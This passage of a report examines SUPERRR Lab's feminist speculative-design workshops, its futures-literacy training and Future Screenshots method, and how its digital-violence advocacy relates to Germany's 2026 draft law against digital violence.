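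The participants didn't have to work any of this out, and setting the scenario almost a thousand years away made these questions easy to skip. The workshop's announcement said they would also identify the actions needed to realize their visions, but HOLO records none for the Papaya Republic. The scenario also has little to do with digital technology. Its description omits the flight register, the most obvious digital system in such a society.

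The account also includes a comment that whoever asks a question sets the context in which others think about it, so feminist organisers might start by letting people write their own questions. The deck's blank cards partly allow this.

### A nearer future at MozFest

At the Mozilla Foundation's MozFest in 2023, Corinna Vetter of SUPERRR and Anastasia Karagianni, co-founder of DATAWO, asked participants to picture online spaces in 2030 without gender-based violence, such as sexual harassment and the leaking of private information. SUPERRR Lab's *Towards Feminist Digital Futures* cites a figure of 38% for the share of women worldwide who have personally experienced such violence through technology.

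The groups again began with a value. They first considered reparations, which meant undoing the unequal power between people who make algorithmic systems and people who are affected by them. That led them to justice, and then to the problem that people seek justice in court only if they trust the courts. They settled on solidarity because it relies on a community instead of an institution. In the second round they applied it to social media and came up with platforms that users design together, making every decision by consensus.

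This idea is much closer to a proposal than the Papaya Republic was, because it is set seven years away and addresses a single problem, but it is still weak. Consensus can work in a group of 20 people who know each other, but on a platform with millions of users, a single harasser could block the rule against harassment. An elected users' council with power over the moderation rules would avoid that flaw and keep most of the idea. Solidarity also can't entirely replace the courts, because a woman whose former partner has published her address needs an enforceable order.

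### What SUPERRR took from earlier projects

SUPERRR acknowledges that it built on other people's work. The first of two important precedents is the Feminist Principles of the Internet, which activists connected to the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network, began drafting in 2014. These principles covered consent, privacy and open-source software.

The second is the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies, a card game inspired by tarot. It started in Rio de Janeiro in November 2017, when Joana Varon's organisation Coding Rights held a small workshop alongside an international conference on AI and inclusion. Varon told DING that inclusion can mean being included in something that others have developed from their own perspective, so she and her colleagues asked what a feminist algorithm would look like. They turned the answers into cards for values, and later added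 situations adapted from the Feminist Principles of the Internet. Other cards stand for objects, or for the bodies and territories of the people who imagine the technology. Players use the cards to invent a technology, and then a joker card prompts them to consider whether it should exist.

Before SUPERRR made its own deck, the artist Clarote developed the Oracle's illustrations as a SUPERRR fellow. Varon called this work the project's first funded activity.

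Most of SUPERRR's values were therefore not new. The lab added a short argument and a working example for each principle, covered supply chains and intimate relationships in one set of principles, and addressed governments and companies directly. Players of the Oracle deck start by inventing something, while players of SUPERRR's deck start with a question about a principle. This is less playful but gives officials more concrete material to work with.

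### Does speculative design reach decision-makers?

Critics have long said that designers' imagined futures end up in galleries. Voss, Revell and Pickard (2015), who practise speculative design themselves, acknowledged in *Speculative Design and the Future of an Ageing Population* that much of this work stays close to the art world and away from the publics it is meant to engage. The two SUPERRR workshops fit the pattern, since one took place at an arts academy and the other at a technology festival.

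Voss and colleagues described what they believed was the first active use of speculative design in British policymaking. The government wanted to know how an ageing population would change the country, so they made six detailed pictures of life in 2040 and discussed them with members of the public in Swansea, Leicester and Manchester. Coloured cards prompted people to say what they liked and disliked, how the scene made them feel, and what they or the authorities should change. A younger participant thought a tower of serviced flats looked like a prison, while a retired one could imagine moving in. A planner could learn from this to make a different case for the building to different people, or to seek different tenants.

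The pictures also misled people. The designers had left out human figures to avoid stereotypes, and every group found the scenes unfriendly or even sinister. Some participants took the lack of rain in Manchester as a sign of climate change, but the designers had left it out because it was hard to draw. Voss and colleagues considered the workshops successful, but their evidence is lively discussion and positive feedback rather than any decision the workshops changed.

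They also describe an earlier case with more political backing. In 2006, Hawaii's state legislature commissioned Stuart Candy and Jake Dunagan to stage four possible futures for about 600 people, including a citizenship ceremony for climate refugees. Afterwards, 92% agreed that the experience was thought-provoking and motivated them to act. That is an impressive response to a performance, but people who say they feel motivated often don't act.

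A related criticism is that privileged and highly educated people make these futures for everyone else. Kwon's (2024) doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, *Understanding Near-Future Technology*, tested a participatory version of the method. Design and architecture students made prototypes about digitally connected public places, and the public saw six of them at two exhibitions. Local policymakers then took part in a workshop where they could use the public's contributions in their discussion. The public and policymakers both took part, but university students still made the prototypes, and the findings are topics for further discussion, not changes in policy.

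Varon told DING that public servants from nine Brazilian ministries also played the Oracle, with members of cooperatives, at an event that the Ministry of Labour co-hosted. One idea was a pair of sandals that would connect the wearer with the ancestral practices of the land they walked on and tell buyers the history of the community that sold them. The sandals are fantasy, but a ministry could pay for a label that tells a cooperative's story.

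Officials took part in Hawaii, Britain and Brazil because a public body had commissioned or hosted the work. That backing probably matters more than the quality of the scenario, although it did not guarantee a decision in any of these cases. The Manchester workshop suggests that SUPERRR could bring a pair of contrasting pictures to such a meeting. The workshop's two pictures showed the same transport system under public and under private control, so participants could compare political choices instead of judging a single future as good or bad. The Papaya Republic would be more useful to a transport ministry as two pictures, one with an equal flight allowance and the other with a tax on frequent flyers.

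## Futures training and gatherings for civil society groups

In 2024 SUPERRR began training other organisations in futures literacy, hoping they would make it part of their everyday work, because people can enjoy an afternoon of imagining the future without changing how they work afterwards. Kloiber's colleagues led most of the training and also organised two-day gatherings where campaigners focused on the future they wanted.

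### Futures literacy and the 2024 pilot

Futures literacy is the ability to imagine, anticipate and plan for different futures, and to question the assumptions behind them. The term comes from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and educational agency, where Riel Miller was head of futures literacy. Miller's *Transforming the Future* (2018) brought together evidence from more than 30 "Futures Literacy Laboratories" on subjects including sport, local labour markets and growing up in Sierra Leone. The premise is that people always rely on some picture of the future when they make decisions, and decide better if they notice which one.

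SUPERRR gave futures literacy a more openly political purpose. Its pilot programme, "Futures Literacy for Civil Society", started on 7 June 2024 in partnership with Futures Probes. In *Futures Literacy for Civil Society*, SUPERRR's Nandita Vasanta wrote that organisations were so busy limiting damage that they had little room for bold utopias. Over three sessions, 15 people from 13 organisations were to explore what a feminist internet for all could look like, and then how to turn their visions into concrete measures.

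Some participants came from organisations that deal with online abuse every day, such as HateAid, which supports the people targeted. Others came from fields less closely tied to the internet, including the HIV charity Deutsche Aidshilfe and Hafiza Merkezi, which documents human rights violations in Turkey. This mix suits a question about an internet "for all", because an HIV charity might think first of dating apps that ask users about their HIV status, which a digital rights group could easily overlook.

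The programme was also very small. At least 11 of the 13 organisations can only have sent one person, and someone who returns alone to a busy office will find it hard to change how their colleagues plan. Vasanta was aware of the gap between the programme's size and its ambitions, and joked that the team were "(perhaps) megalomaniacs" for believing that people can produce and share knowledge fairly.

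### The Political Imagination Toolkit

The pilot led to a free toolkit, which SUPERRR and Futures Probes published in early 2025. SUPERRR Lab's *What If?* describes it as a loose collection of analytical methods, bodily and visual practices, reflective exercises and introductions to concepts. The bodily practices include a recorded meditation. Salih Gürkan Çakar designed the toolkit by hand, as both a manual and a work of art.

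In an analytical exercise, participants might ask who benefits when people call a technology inevitable. A visual exercise lets them show a future they can't yet argue for, and reflection can help them see why they find some futures easier to picture than others. Meditation may help people who read threats and hate speech for work calm down enough to imagine a good future.

SUPERRR argues that imagining the future is never neutral, because it requires time, money and tolerable living conditions that many people lack. This is a good reason to train groups that rarely get the chance. The lab also claims that a society's narratives determine what its members can imagine, and that imagination in turn determines the narratives. The first part of this claim is too strong, because it implies that no toolkit could help people imagine anything beyond their society's existing narratives.

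### How Future Screenshots works

Shortly before the toolkit was finished, SUPERRR added a method by Mushon Zer-Aviv, a designer in Tel Aviv and board member of the Israeli-Palestinian peace movement A Land for All. Zer-Aviv developed it during the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when most people around him could no longer imagine a future. In *Future Screenshots*, Zer-Aviv (2024) says he was inspired by a fake edition of *The New York Times* that activists handed out in Manhattan in November 2008. It was dated eight months ahead and announced the end of the Iraq war. His method uses fake phone screenshots, which anyone can scribble in a minute or two without the money and skill needed to make a fake newspaper.

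Participants first work alone for about ten minutes and try to make at least five screenshots on phone-shaped cards. The cards come in six templates: a social media post, a chat, a notification, a map, a photo and a question for a future AI agent. Participants draw futures they want and futures they fear. At the bottom of each card they name a change in one or two words, such as "pandemic" or "elections", and circle whether the screenshot comes from before, during or after it. They don't use dates because Zer-Aviv wants them to think about how a period feels to the people living through it.

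Maya Van Leemput, a futures researcher, wrote a chat in which someone congratulates Rony on becoming a grandfather, and Rony replies that the baby looked beautiful in the candlelight. The chat takes place after a solar flare, which is noted at the bottom of the card. A strong solar storm can knock out power grids, which may be why there were candles. Zer-Aviv liked the card because it cast doubt on the assumption in his own templates that people will still have working phones.

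The group then sorts the screenshots by likelihood. Nine strings stretched across the room form a cone that widens from left to right. The middle string is for the "projected" future, the one people expect if present trends continue. The strings on either side are for probable, plausible, possible and preposterous futures. Each participant presents one screenshot, marks it with a blue clip if they want that future or a red one if they want to prevent it, and hangs it on a string. They can use both clips if they have mixed feelings. Later, everyone puts stickers on the screenshots they want to explore further.

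The exercise doesn't test the group's judgments of likelihood, and activists who agree with each other may all be wrong in the same way. But disagreement about where a card belongs can be informative. In a 2026 workshop, a participant from Gaza imagined hotels there fully booked because of Israeli-Palestinian summer camps. Many people would call that preposterous, but the participant remembered that in 1999 their family couldn't find a hotel room in Gaza because so many Israelis were on holiday there.

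Finally, the group returns to the present. In the version for activists, participants discuss which current developments make the futures on the strings more or less likely, and where they could influence them. Each person then draws one more screenshot of something they plausibly intend to do soon. Zer-Aviv's shorter workshops, some only an hour long, may leave out most of this stage. They can still lift people's spirits but are less likely to change an organisation's plans.

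SUPERRR held its own workshop with Zer-Aviv on 7 February 2025, about two weeks before a federal election in which the far-right AfD came second. Publix's *Building Anti-Fascist Futures* (2025) announced a four-hour session with Zer-Aviv and SUPERRR's Zara Rahman as the speakers. Forty people took part, according to SUPERRR Lab.

### What participants got out of it

Zer-Aviv wrote in December 2024 that more than a thousand people had tried the method. They included opposition members of parliament, who labelled their screenshots "opposition", "election" or "coalition" instead of choosing their own changes. The figure shows that people want such workshops, but it doesn't measure what participants do afterwards.

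The most detailed account of participants' reactions comes from another host, the Center for Artistic Activism. In its *All about our political imagination workshops with Mushon Zer-Aviv*, one participant says that their outlook is "incredibly catastrophic" and that dwelling on futures they want to prevent would keep them in bed. Picturing a good future was a way for this person to keep going, which is a real benefit in a field where many people burn out, even if it doesn't lead to legal change.

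The centre also ran a longer strategy workshop in April 2026, where teams drew the future if they succeeded, if they failed and if they did nothing. Zer-Aviv told them that considering the third future had led some organisations to cancel projects they had been planning for months, because they realised that others were better placed to do the work. If so, the method can save a small organisation a lot of wasted effort, a more practical result than most futures workshops produce. But Zer-Aviv invented the method, and the centre, which hosted the workshops and chose the quotations, does not name the organisations in its account. It planned to ask participants later how their work had progressed.

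### The Digital Futures Gatherings of 2022 and 2025

Before SUPERRR offered campaigners training, it brought them together on a larger scale at the first Digital Futures Gathering, in Berlin on 1 and 2 September 2022. SUPERRR organised the event with Aspiration, an American non-profit that helps activists use technology and run events. Aspiration counted more than 50 researchers, activists and other practitioners, and described the aim as moving their thinking "from reactive to proactive", which addressed Kloiber's complaint about civil society. Participants also helped make a website from the ideas they had developed.

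The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Green party, hosted a public evening with SUPERRR and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the liberal Free Democrats. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Digital Futures* (2022) announced that the meeting would focus on the climate crisis and the growing social divide, not on the underlying technology. Kloiber moderated it with Yolanda Rother. The speakers included Jan Philipp Albrecht, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the GDPR.

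Research from the same year fits Kloiber's 2020 diagnosis that exchange with decision-makers was lacking better than it fits her later call for bolder visions. Careful Trouble, a British group that does foresight work, studied the digital rights movement with the technologist Mallory Knodel for the Open Society Foundations. Careful Trouble's *2022* (2022) found that the movement had plenty of foresight but that policymakers often ignored it. The organisers of the Berlin evening were aware of this problem, since one of their questions was how politics and civil society could cooperate better.

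The second gathering, held over two days in early October 2025, was about the same size but had a much narrower subject. About 55 people from across Europe discussed digital futures free of violence. A narrow subject makes it easier to move from visions to proposals, because participants can compare what they want with a particular law or service.

Hannah Lichtenthäler leads SUPERRR's work in this area. SUPERRR Lab's *Digital Violence* project uses the term for hate speech, the publication of private information or intimate images, and "stalkerware", software for spying on someone's phone. The project aims to bring out tensions between the movements that deal with such abuse and to find common ground. One possible tension is that a group supporting victims wants to unmask an anonymous harasser, while a digital rights group wants to protect anonymity, including that of a woman hiding from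 her former husband.

### Safety without policing and punishment

According to SUPERRR Lab's *Bye Bye 2025* (2025), participants at the 2025 gathering explored futures without "carceral logics". "Carceral" means relating to prisons, and the phrase describes the habit of treating police and punishment as the natural answer to violence. The lab wanted to start instead with what people need to be safe, online and offline.

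SUPERRR says that digital violence is "not a glitch in the system" but grows out of the same patriarchal, racist and ableist structures as violence offline. Imprisoning one offender leaves those structures in place. Some of the people most at risk also have good reasons to avoid the police, such as not having a residence permit.

Chayn Italia's course Radia prepares women's aid staff for cases such as a woman discovering that her former partner is reading her messages. She needs someone who can find the stalkerware and remove it without alerting him too early. She may also need a new phone, somewhere else to live and a counsellor who understands both the technology and the abuse. A criminal trial may come a year later, if at all, and does little to meet her immediate needs.

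But she may also need the state to use force. If the man ignores a court order to stay away, someone, usually the police, has to stop him. Criminal law also lets investigators seize his phone and check whether he is spying on other women. SUPERRR is right that punishment is a poor starting point, but a safety policy that gave it up entirely would leave people unprotected against the most persistent offenders.

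### From vision to a German law

The gathering's ideas could inform a law against digital violence that Germany had been planning since 2023. In April of that year, the justice ministry published a paper setting out the law's key points. Telecommunications and messenger companies would have to hand over users' names and data such as IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *The German Ministry of Justice’s Guidelines* (2023). Victims could then find out whom to take to court.

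In its statement that May, SUPERRR Lab (2023) welcomed the initiative but thought the paper didn't go far enough. The lab pointed out that digital violence affects many people besides women, especially those who face several forms of discrimination, and drives them off the internet. It also referred to the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women. A blog post the following month was headlined "The best strategy against digital violence is protecting those affected".

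The 2025 gathering shared this concern for the people affected but went further, imagining a future free of carceral logics. That future does not fit easily with the Istanbul Convention, which requires states to prosecute offenders as well as prevent violence and protect victims. SUPERRR could reconcile the two by treating prosecution as a last resort, but a government can't abandon prosecution altogether and still fulfil the treaty.

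Das NETTZ (2023), a network against online hate, mentioned SUPERRR's Feminist Tech Principles in its submission to the ministry that June, along with the lab's work on a method for assessing technology's effects on different groups. This is better evidence of influence than SUPERRR's own account, because another organisation found the principles useful enough to cite. However, it shows influence on an ally, and das NETTZ later joined the 2024 pilot.

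The ministry produced a discussion draft but no law before the parliamentary term ended. A new draft followed on 16 April 2026, according to *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes* (2026), in which Germany's trade union federation (DGB) welcomed it. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes gegen digitale Gewalt* describes the draft's three main elements: a right to information about perpetrators, court-ordered suspension of accounts and changes to criminal law.

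Other organisations' criticisms of this draft resemble what SUPERRR said three years earlier. The Deutscher Frauenrat (2026), an umbrella group for women's organisations, objected that the draft defined digital violence mainly as a list of criminal offences and did not mention the Istanbul Convention. The Deutscher Juristinnenbund (2026), an association of women lawyers, wrote that the draft concentrated on identifying individual perpetrators, when victims also needed quick, simple protection against abuse spreading or happening again.

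RAV (2026), an association of civil rights lawyers, came closest to the gathering's position. It criticised the tougher criminal law and described violence as an expression of social power. It also warned that victims could get the promised IP addresses only if companies stored everyone's, regardless of suspicion. The right to information would therefore help some victims by making everyone easier to trace, including people who use the internet to hide from an abuser.

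On 7 October 2026, a year after the gathering, the cabinet adopted the bill. The Bundesregierung's *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt* (2026) presents it as a way to close gaps in criminal law. Köver's *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* (2026) reported that ministers had added offences for fake accounts and for accessing videos of rape, and a right to have criminal content deleted. People who misuse someone's identity online or secretly film someone in a sauna could go to prison, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Kabinett beschließt Strafen für sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026).

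The new offences take the law further from the future imagined at the gathering, but the right to deletion can limit the harm without anyone going to prison. Suspending an account can too, although a determined harasser will open another one. The Weizenbaum Institute, which studies digital society, found in *Gesetz gegen digitale Gewalt* (2026) that the government had taken up some demands but that gaps in protection remained.

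It is hard to credit SUPERRR with the improvements. Several larger organisations had asked for better protection, and SUPERRR's entry in parliament's lobbying register, updated in July 2026, still described the 2023 paper and the lab's response to it. Lobbyregister's *Eckpunktepapier gegen Digitale Gewalt* (2024) contains none of the gathering's ideas, though as a formal record it may not cover everything the lab does.

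The bill was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The government expected it to lead to 3,810 additional proceedings a year (Dobler, 2026, *Digitale Gewalt*). That is few for a country of more than 80 million people, and most victims of digital violence would probably never use the new law. SUPERRR could therefore ask parliament to pay for counselling centres and technicians who remove stalkerware, which even supporters of tougher sentences could accept.
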